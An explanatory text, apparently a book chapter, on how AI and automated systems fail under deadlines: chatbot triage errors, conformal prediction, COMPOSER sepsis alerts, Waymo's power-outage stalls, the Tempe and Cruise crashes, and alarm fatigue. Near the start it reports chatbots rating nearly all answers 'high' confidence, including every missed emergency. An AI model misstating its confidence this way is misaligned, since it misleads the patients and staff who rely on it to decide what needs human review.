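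Most of the chatbots' errors were over-triage: in 763 of 786 errors, they rated a case as more urgent than it was. Their accuracy, averaged over the four urgency levels, was 53.2 percent. They ranked the cases by urgency fairly well but set the thresholds between levels too low. Much of the inaccuracy came from these thresholds, since a simple relabelling rule fitted to each chatbot raised accuracy on newly worded messages about the same cases from 51.4 to 68.2 percent without increasing missed emergencies.

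Of the 1,665 confidence ratings available, 95.6 percent were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. Even if every answer without a "high" rating was wrong, at least 44 percent of the high-confidence answers (about 700 of roughly 1,590) must also have disagreed with the intended level. "High" has no exact numerical value, but few people would use it for answers that were right at most 56 percent of the time.

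Some of these disagreements reflect ambiguous cases. Two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63 percent of the time, so a chatbot's answer could differ from the intended level and still be reasonable. But ambiguous cases call for lower confidence, and the chatbots almost never expressed uncertainty. The experiment used complete, artificial messages and did not test whether a chatbot would ask for missing facts or how real patients would respond to the advice.

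A rule that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would not work with these ratings. In this study, it would have sent at most about 75 of the 1,665 rated answers for review and none of the 23 missed emergencies. A stricter cut-off would not help because "high" is the top rating, so every answer would have to be reviewed. The rule could even do harm if staff took the lack of a referral as a sign that the answer was safe.

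Disagreement between answers might be a better measure of doubt. Asking the same chatbot again helps little. When 13 of the chatbots answered the same messages three times, all three answers agreed in 91 percent of cases, and taking the majority answer raised the share of emergencies they caught only from 94.3 to 94.9 percent. Comparing different chatbots looks more promising, because most of them were right in each of the nine cases that any of them missed. But in the panic case, a second chatbot chosen at random would have repeated the error 43 percent of the time. Before relying on any such signal, a hospital should check how many of its past missed emergencies the signal would have flagged for a person to review.

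## Declining to decide: abstention and fallback under a deadline

If a system's confidence separates its likely errors from its likely correct answers, it can answer only when that confidence is above a chosen level and pass the other cases to a person. This is *selective prediction*. Suppose that the monitor on the hypothetical ward classifies 1,000 patients:

| Confidence needed to answer | Share answered | Errors among the answers | Patients left for staff |
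|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| 80% | 70% | 4% | 300 |
| 95% | 40% | 1% | 600 |

A *risk–coverage curve* plots the error rate against the share of cases answered. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways for engineers to choose a point on it. They can fix the highest error rate they will accept and answer as many cases as possible, or fix the share to answer and minimize the error rate. A ward whose staff have time to review only 300 patients would have to fix the share.

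In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) set a limit on the error rate of a program that makes five guesses at the object in a picture. They could guarantee, with 99.9 percent probability, that all five guesses would be wrong for no more than 2 percent of the pictures it answered. To stay within that limit, the program declined to answer for about 40 percent of the pictures.

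### Conformal prediction on nine patients

Selective prediction works badly when confidence scores are unreliable, as the chatbots' were. *Conformal prediction*, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) traces to Vovk and colleagues in 2005, gives a guarantee even if the model is badly calibrated. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The usual version works like this:

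1. Take nine past patients who played no part in training the monitor, and whose true condition the doctors know.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the monitor gave to the true condition. If it gave a bleeding patient an 85 percent probability of bleeding, the score is 0.15. Suppose the nine scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.70.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10 percent. With *n* past patients, the cut-off is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. That is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the cut-off is the ninth score, 0.70.
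4. For a new patient, keep every condition that would score 0.70 or less, which means every condition with a probability of at least 30 percent.

If the monitor gives a new patient a 90 percent probability of bleeding, only "bleeding" stays in the set, and the monitor calls the staff. If it gives 55 percent, both "bleeding" and "not bleeding" stay in, and the monitor declines to decide.

The guarantee comes from ranking the ten patients by score. If the new patient resembles the other nine, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places, so it has only a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest. The set therefore contains the true condition at least 90 percent of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model will produce larger sets and so abstain more often. Nine patients are too few for a 95 percent guarantee, because the formula would then use the tenth-smallest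 score, and there are only nine. The version in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) treats the missing score as infinite, so every answer stays in the set. A useful 95 percent guarantee requires at least 19 past patients.

The guarantee is an average over all patients. If 1 percent of patients are bleeding, the sets could leave out "bleeding" for every one of them and still contain the truth 99 percent of the time. The hospital can prevent this by calculating a separate cut-off from past patients who were bleeding, if it has enough of them.

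The new case must also resemble the past ones. Formally, the cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability distribution. Moving the monitor to a children's ward would break this assumption. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) replaces the guarantee of 1 − α with the weaker 1 − α − η, where η accounts for the departure from exchangeability. If an emergency is unlike anything in the hospital's records, η may be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

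### Silence is also an action

A risk–coverage curve leaves out harm from the cases a system doesn't answer, but under a deadline those cases keep getting worse. Suppose the ward monitor refers a doubtful case at 02:20 to a doctor, who takes 15 minutes to look at it. By 02:35, it is five minutes too late for a call to help, and the patient goes into shock just as if the monitor had done nothing. Abstention helps only if the wait for a reviewer, the review and the response all fit into the time left in the decision window; otherwise, it amounts to choosing the fallback.

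How confident a system should be before it answers therefore depends on how much harm the fallback does. Let *W* be the harm from a wrong answer, *F* the harm from the fallback, and *p* the probability that the answer is right. If a right answer does no harm, answering is better when

(1 − p)W < F, or equivalently p > 1 − F/W.

An automatic train that can't tell whether the track ahead is clear can stop. If going ahead wrongly does 1,000 times as much harm as stopping, the train should go ahead only when it is more than 99.9 percent sure. Pilots on approach can't stop the aircraft, but they can break off the landing and climb away, which uses fuel and leaves them still having to land. For a patient in shock, waiting is harmful. If delay does 80 percent as much harm as the wrong treatment, doctors should act on a diagnosis once it is more than 20 percent likely.

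*F* also depends on the surroundings. Stopping is usually safe for a train, but not if the train is on fire in a tunnel.

### COMPOSER

COMPOSER, a deep-learning model from the University of California San Diego, predicts sepsis but can decline to make a prediction. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues trained and tested it on records of 515,720 patients from two health systems (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021). Every hour, the model condenses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers. It compares that list with two collections of past examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. For each collection, it calculates the share of examples that are at least as unusual as the new case. If the share is 5 percent or less for both collections, the model marks the hour "indeterminate"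 and makes no prediction.

COMPOSER abstains when a patient's data look unfamiliar, for example because many measurements are missing, whereas the nine-patient method abstains when two answers are both plausible. COMPOSER can still give a confident wrong answer about a familiar-looking patient. The 5 percent is not a guaranteed limit on abstentions, because the researchers selected the examples for good results rather than at random. In intensive care, the model marked 25 to 28 percent of hours without sepsis as indeterminate, and 12 to 14 percent of hours with sepsis.

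Typically, about 1 percent of patients with sepsis had every relevant hour marked indeterminate and so received no prediction. But in one emergency department, COMPOSER's alarms came a median of 2.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics, so even a single hour's abstention could use up nearly half of that lead.

In emergency departments at the second health system, COMPOSER gave 78 percent fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network with the same inputs. Positive predictive value was nearly the same, at 13.4 percent compared with 13.0. If both figures count alarms in the same way, correct alarms must have fallen by almost the same percentage as false ones. COMPOSER did not necessarily miss more patients as a result, because one patient can set off many alarms. It gave at least one correct alarm for about 90 percent of patients with sepsis.

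Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied what happened when two San Diego emergency departments started using COMPOSER in December 2022. Nurses saw an alert when they opened a high-risk patient's chart, with fewer than two alerts per nurse per month. In more than half of cases, the nurse chose to notify a doctor immediately.

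| Patients with sepsis | Before (705 days) | Expected without COMPOSER | After (145 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 5,065 | | 1,152 |
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (range 9.8–13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Received the full recommended care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

Boussina and colleagues estimate that 22 more patients survived than would have without the alerts. Their estimate corresponds to a 1.9-point drop in the death rate, but the measured rate fell by only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from their statistical model, which predicted that the rate would rise. Deaths fell significantly at one hospital but not at the other. The study had no comparison group from the same months, and staff had also received training, which could have improved care by itself.

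The study's definition of sepsis could also have made the result look better than it was. A patient counted only if doctors had ordered a blood culture and several days of antibiotics. An alert that prompts doctors to do this for milder cases adds survivors to the count and lowers the death rate without saving anyone. The departments recorded more cases after the change, about 7.9 a day compared with 7.2. Winter infections could explain the increase, and patients were about equally ill at the onset of sepsis in both periods, which makes it less likely that the alert added many milder cases.

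The study did not compare COMPOSER with a version that never abstains, so it can't show whether abstention saved lives. Shashikumar and colleagues had already acknowledged that it was unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. A nurse who gets no alert for either patient cannot tell them apart, so the fallback is ordinary care. That is reasonable as long as nobody takes the absence of an alert as reassurance.

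No randomised trial of COMPOSER appears to have been published since. UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2026) describes a study in the same health system that tested language models for assessing the quality of sepsis care, not COMPOSER's alerts.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go, then waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company adopted these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment.

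Waymo and the city both described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. The first account below is from Waymo (2026), and the second is from the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Waymo | The city |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Cars meet the first dark lights and cross them without notable trouble. | |
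| 2:20 | | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo car to make room for others. |
| About 5:00 | Requests far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down. | |
| 5:28 | | Staff call Waymo's hotline about a stalled car in the path of an ambulance. |
| 5:43–5:53 | | A dispatcher waits on hold about a car that is blocking a fire crew. |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends the service. | Staff call again about the car in the ambulance's path. |
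| 6:00–8:00 | | Reports of stalled cars reach their peak. |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo had 829 cars in the area during the outage, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that more than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents, up from six the previous Saturday, but acknowledges that city records can't fully separate the effects of stalled cars from those of the power cut.

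Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, so their driving software could usually handle them. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The rule of asking and waiting makes sense for one car at one dark light, because a remote worker is free and a few seconds' delay harms nobody. The power cut gave hundreds of cars a reason to ask at once. Each request lengthened the wait for the others, and each waiting car added to the traffic. Stanford CIS notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, which is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each car separately. In the formula's terms, Waymo had chosen a confidence level that suited the small *F* of one stopped car, but *F* grew with every car that stopped.

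City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. Waymo's filing does not mention this, but if it happened, more remote staff would not have helped those cars.

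Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. A company director said in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that cars at dark traffic lights in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This removes the queue, but also a safety check when traffic is most disordered. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often remote workers used to stop a car from making a dangerous crossing, which Waymo's accounts don't report.

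ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, and that the mayor then asked the state for standards covering emergencies and major events. A crowded holiday is a different problem from a power cut, so the gridlock doesn't show that the fix for dark traffic lights failed.

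### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose that *c* reviewers each need *m* minutes per request, so together they answer c/m requests a minute. If requests arrive at a faster rate *r*, the backlog after *t* minutes is (r − c/m)t, and a request that arrives then has to wait

(rm/c − 1)t minutes.

Suppose ten reviewers each need half a minute per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. Normally 12 requests arrive each minute, but a power cut raises that to 30. An answer is useful only if a reviewer starts on the request within two minutes.

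| Minutes into the surge | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1 minute |
| 4 | 40 | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 60 | 600 | 30 minutes |

After four minutes, every new request waits too long. The reviewers still answer 20 a minute, but if they take the oldest request first, all their answers are soon late. If the surge ends after 20 minutes, clearing the 200 waiting requests takes another 25, because the team can answer only eight more requests a minute than normally arrive. A lag like this may be one reason reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, although many cars were also stuck in traffic.

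Long waits can happen even when reviewers can keep up on average, because requests arrive in bunches. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals, if a single reviewer takes an average of half a minute per request, the average wait is half a minute when the reviewer is busy 50 percent of the time and four and a half minutes when the reviewer is busy 90 percent of the time.

Waymo told city supervisors that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its whole fleet, according to CBS News. If the 7,000 crossings took place over six hours and every one prompted a request, about 19 requests arrived per minute. Seventy people could keep up as long as each request took less than about three and a half minutes, so the average load doesn't explain the backlog. The requests must have come in bunches or taken a long time to answer, or most of the staff must have been busy with other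 cars. If all 829 cars had asked at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would have waited about six minutes.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Waymo would have needed about 210 people, three times as many as it had on duty, to answer all 829 cars within two minutes. Keeping that many people on standby for a rare event is expensive, and a larger fleet or a bigger disaster would still overwhelm them.

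In some queues, reviewers can save time by discarding requests that are too old to matter. They can't discard a request from a self-driving car stopped in the road, because the car will still be there after ten minutes without an answer. The car needs a fallback it can carry out on its own, such as pulling over to the kerb after 30 seconds, before traffic leaves it no room to move.

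## How one error leads to others

*Cascading harm* occurs when one error triggers further errors in other components, people or systems. In October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and its software misjudged which part of the car had hit her. Because of that error, the car tried to pull over, which is usually a safe fallback, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cascading harm takes three forms. In a chain inside one system, one component passes a wrong result to the next, as in that car. In a chain across organisations, the wrong result reaches people who can't see how doubtful it was or don't hear that it has been withdrawn. This happened at Kenwood High School, where armed police arrived because of a gun alert that had already been cancelled. In a *common-cause failure*, many copies of one model go wrong together because they share a weakness and meet the same conditions.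 A check between two steps can break a chain, but a check that relies on another copy of the same model won't stop a common-cause failure.

### A time budget for braking

Suppose an automated car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) detects an object 45 metres ahead and can brake at 7 m/s². Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the braking rate, or about 13.8 metres. It can therefore travel another 31.2 metres, for about 2.2 seconds, before it has to brake.

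Now suppose the software keeps reclassifying the object, for example from a vehicle to a bicycle. Each change delays the software's prediction of the object's path by 0.8 seconds, because it has to observe the object afresh first.

| Reclassifications | Braking starts after | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 45 m | Stops 31 m short |
| 1 | 0.8 s | 33.9 m | Stops 20 m short |
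| 2 | 1.6 s | 22.8 m | Stops 9 m short |
| 3 | 2.4 s | 11.7 m | Hits the object at 20 km/h |
| 4 | 3.2 s | 0.6 m | Hits the object at 49 km/h |

An engineer who tested the classifier alone might accept a delay of 0.8 seconds, since the car still stops with 20 metres to spare. But delays from different components can add up. If the software also pauses for a second to confirm the danger before braking, two reclassifications are enough to cause a collision at about 30 km/h.

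### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car lost time in both of these ways and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had modified to drive itself, and it was travelling at about 45 mph with an Uber employee in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software made of her:

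| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
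| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, but the wrong labels need not have been fatal, because a car should also brake for a bicycle crossing its path. The greater problem was that each time the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. Without them, it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It calculated her path as if she were standing still or, once a label had lasted long enough, moving along the next lane like ordinary traffic.

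The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Within those limits, a car at this speed needs about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The software first detected the woman about 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised the danger only about 1.2 seconds before impact. This was a late detection because it came about 0.9 seconds too late for the car to stop in time.

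The software then waited another second. Uber had added this pause, called "action suppression", because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the driver was supposed to take over, but no alert told her that the pause had begun. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software could not prevent the collision within its braking limits. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

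A check against false braking can be worthwhile, but this one delayed braking by a full second even when impact was only 1.2 seconds away. Police found that the car could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. At that rate, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, and it had about 22 left when the pause began. Because brakes take a moment to reach full force, the car would probably still have hit her if it had braked without the pause, but at a much lower speed.

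Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber's system switched it off while the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

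Uber's software left emergencies to the driver. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and it rarely checked whether that person was paying attention.

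Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, removed the pause, and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. In the company's simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. As with Google's rerun of the 2023 earthquake, the engineers already knew which case they had to fix. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this doesn't show that the car could do without the pause at 45 mph.

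A more recent collision shows how much early braking can help even when a car can't stop in time. In January 2026, a child ran into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If so, braking removed almost nine-tenths of the car's kinetic energy. Waymo also says that an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph, but that figure comes from the company's own model.

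### The Cruise crash

The car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco belonged to Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The company commissioned the investigation and, as Koopman (2024) notes, the technical part is redacted. It still gives a detailed account of how the errors followed one another on 2 October 2023:

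1. A Nissan with a human driver hit the pedestrian, who landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The Cruise car braked only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before it hit her. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.
2. She was lying face down, and the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. To work out where the impact had occurred, the collision software used the last tracked position, which was wrong. It recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.
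3. For a side impact, the software chose a milder response. It pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the place as a suitable one to stop.
5. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the car set off with the pedestrian underneath. It reached 7.7 mph and stopped after about 20 feet, because one wheel was turning differently from the others and the software took this for a fault in the car.

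The software misjudged where the pedestrian was. Recognising her more reliably would not by itself have changed the response, because after a collision the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. A correct map would probably have kept the car in place despite the location error, so fixing either the location error or the map might have prevented the dragging.

The car's sensors also captured evidence that it should have stopped. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the collision until the car came to rest, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not track them. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

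In Tempe, waiting was dangerous because the car was still approaching the woman. The Cruise car had already stopped, so waiting would have done little harm. It should have moved only if it was almost certain that nobody was underneath, and that certainty isn't possible when a car has just hit someone and its system hasn't located them.

### Errors that pass between organisations

After the crash, Cruise gave the authorities and the public incomplete information. Shortly after midnight, staff drafted a statement for reporters that the car had come "to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the pedestrian. They didn't yet know that the car had then dragged the pedestrian. By morning, more than 100 employees knew, including some who were about to brief regulators. They planned to show the full video rather than describe the crash, but in three meetings, poor internet connections probably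 kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, three weeks after the crash.

In an earlier case from military air defence, people had to act within about a minute. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The Patriot is conventional automation and does not learn. Britain's official board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, using criteria that were too broad. The aircraft did not answer the electronic signal that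 identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The missing reply seemed to confirm the computer's classification, but a broken transmitter would also have produced no reply. The battery also lacked much of its communications equipment, which made it harder to check with others who might have known where the Tornado was. Before acting on two pieces of evidence that appear to agree, a crew needs to know whether an ordinary fault could explain one of them.

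A human check can also introduce an error. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings, the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody was hurt.

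The car was safe until it received the wrong answer, and it could have stayed where it was until the stop arms folded away, with only a short delay. Waymo could also require a second opinion when a worker's answer conflicts with what the cameras show, although the preliminary findings don't include how confident the software was that the signals were on. When the NTSB opened its investigation in January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the inquiry could take 12 to 14 months.

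### When many copies share a fault

The Austin error was one of many. By late January 2026, the city's school district had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, and Atlanta's had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Blad. Because the cars share software, a fault can recur wherever the fleet operates, while a human driver who misunderstands the rule endangers children only on their own routes. One update can also correct every car, if the update works. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to fix the problem, but the Austin district said violations continued.

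In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). According to the agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. This suggests the update was not a complete fix, but it could still have helped, because the cars may have met very different numbers of school buses before and after it. The review has not reached a finding. Waymo says it has had no citations since March and that its cars handle school buses more safely than human drivers do.

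These incidents share a fault, but they happened on different days. Some people fear that shared models will cause failures across a country's infrastructure all at once. Suppose that two neighbouring towns each have a flood model that misses one flood in ten, and each town can warn the other. If the models err independently, both will miss the same flood only 1 percent of the time. If the towns run the same model on the same rainfall data, that rises to 10 percent. Each town's model is no worse than before, but neither town can rely on the other as a backup.

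Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often let *p* be the chance that one system fails and *β* the share of its failures that come from a cause common to both. Then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

| Share of misses with a common cause (*β*) | Floods that both towns miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% |

Even a 10 percent overlap nearly doubles the number of floods that both towns miss. Buying models from different companies should reduce the overlap but may not remove it, because the models may have learned from similar data. In the test of psychiatric triage, seven of 15 chatbots missed the same patient with severe panic. If each had missed emergencies independently at the average rate of 5.5 percent, the chance of seven or more missing a given patient would have been less than one in 100,000. Something about that case evidently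 misled models from several companies.

Chigullapally and colleagues list synchronised failure among the side effects of AI in industry but offer little evidence that it happens. Their main example of a cascade is the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, whose shutdown disrupted supplies along the East Coast. That harm spread from a single company, and its cause was a criminal attack rather than a model's error. They also mention Mirai, malicious software that took over insecure internet-connected devices and used them to overwhelm websites. Mirai is a closer comparison because many devices shared a weakness, but it too was a deliberate attack.

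The evidence for simultaneous failures is better within a single service than across several. A San Francisco power cut led many Waymo cars to ask for help at once, and a shared communications fault gave three earthquake stations in Nevada false readings at the same moment. The idea that AI will cause simultaneous failures across hospitals, power grids and transport is still conjecture. That would require the same model, or models with the same weakness, in all of these places, a trigger that reaches them at once, and no independent backup. A hospital monitor and a power grid rarely use the same data. Even hospitals with the same sepsis model set different alarm thresholds, and their patients fall ill at different times.

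A faulty software update could reach every copy of a system on the same day, even if the copies use different data. Operators can reduce this risk by updating a few sites first and keeping a backup that relies on different evidence. For example, a town could pair its rainfall model with a simple gauge that sounds an alarm when the river rises.

### Finding the chains in advance

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous chains before an accident. Safety engineers have used it for years in other industries, and Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt it to systems that contain AI. It has four steps:

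1. List the losses to prevent, such as a pedestrian's death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car moving towards a person.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what those commands control, and what information comes back.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could lead to each unsafe command.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The Tempe and Cruise crashes supply an example of each:

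| What goes wrong | Unsafe command | What leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| The command is missing | The car doesn't brake hard for a person in its path. | The software leaves emergencies to a driver who is looking down. |
| The command itself is harmful | The car pulls over with a person underneath. | The software relies on the wrong position for that person. |
| The command comes at the wrong time | The car plans to slow down only just before impact. | Each new label erases the person's history, and a pause uses up another second. |
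| The command ends too soon | The car stops and then moves off almost immediately. | The map mislabels the edge of the lane. |

Each row can be turned into a design rule. The second, for example, suggests that a car that may have hit a person must not move again until someone has confirmed where that person is.

Barrett and colleagues argue that a system can be dangerous even when every component behaves as intended, and both crashes support this. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the Cruise crash. Investigators looking only for broken parts would therefore have missed much of what went wrong.

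Such a table is much easier to fill in after a crash than before one. STPA users find only the chains they think of, and the method doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Barrett and colleagues demonstrate their version on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats, and leave systems with several AI agents to later work. But some chains should be easy to foresee. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed track to train its drivers to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, but its software wasn't designed to predict that anyone would do so.

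## People who must act on an alarm at once

A sepsis alert helps a patient only when a nurse or doctor acts on it. Staff may have just minutes to decide whether to believe the alert, and they can trust it too little or too much.

*Alarm fatigue* occurs when people face so many alarms that they respond more slowly, ignore some or switch them off. The *cry-wolf effect* is narrower, with people responding less because earlier alarms were false. Staff can suffer from alarm fatigue even if every alarm is correct, when most need no action. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of AI in nursing, reports that technically accurate tools brought no benefit when they added to alarm fatigue or disrupted the work.

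*Automation bias* is the opposite fault, giving a system's output more weight than the evidence justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a danger because no alarm has sounded.

### Compliance and reliance

Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is relaxing when it is silent. Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction in the early 2000s. Suppose that the monitor on the hypothetical ward watches 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are bleeding, and that the hospital can choose between two alarm thresholds:

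| Threshold | Bleeds caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Patients without an alarm who are bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 180 | 10% | 1 in 801 |
| High | 12 | 8 | 60% | 1 in 123 |

With the low threshold, nurses find that most alarms are false, so they stop hurrying to the bed, but they can safely relax when the monitor is silent. With the high threshold, nurses should respond quickly to an alarm but keep checking the other patients. False alarms therefore mainly reduce compliance, which is how readily nurses respond to an alarm, while misses mainly reduce reliance, which is how much they trust the monitor's silence. Less reliance can be useful because a nurse who keeps checking may find a bleed that the monitor missed, but the checks take time.

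In practice, compliance with alarms and reliance on silence are not fully separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in 2007 with 32 students, who watched a simulated system for faults while doing a tracking task. An aid that missed faults mainly reduced the students' reliance, but one that gave false alarms reduced both. One possible reason is that people notice nearly every false alarm but few misses. A nurse who has answered ten false alarms may decide that the monitor is unreliable and stop trusting its silence too.

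*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) cites this study among several in which false alarms damaged performance and trust more than misses did. Müller cautions that most of them used difficult detection tasks. Another study found that the two kinds of error damaged trust about equally when both were easy to see.

Müller's own three experiments tested how people judge errors they can see. Participants looked at series of images of people near railway tracks, in which a simulated AI had highlighted everyone it had supposedly detected. In the first experiment, 33 participants rated the AI from 0 to 100 on 48 series. Sometimes it missed a person who was small, half hidden or in an unusual posture, and sometimes one in plain sight. An instruction video explained that the AI's only task was to find people and that it could not judge danger.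 Even so, the position of the people in the images relative to the tracks influenced the ratings most.

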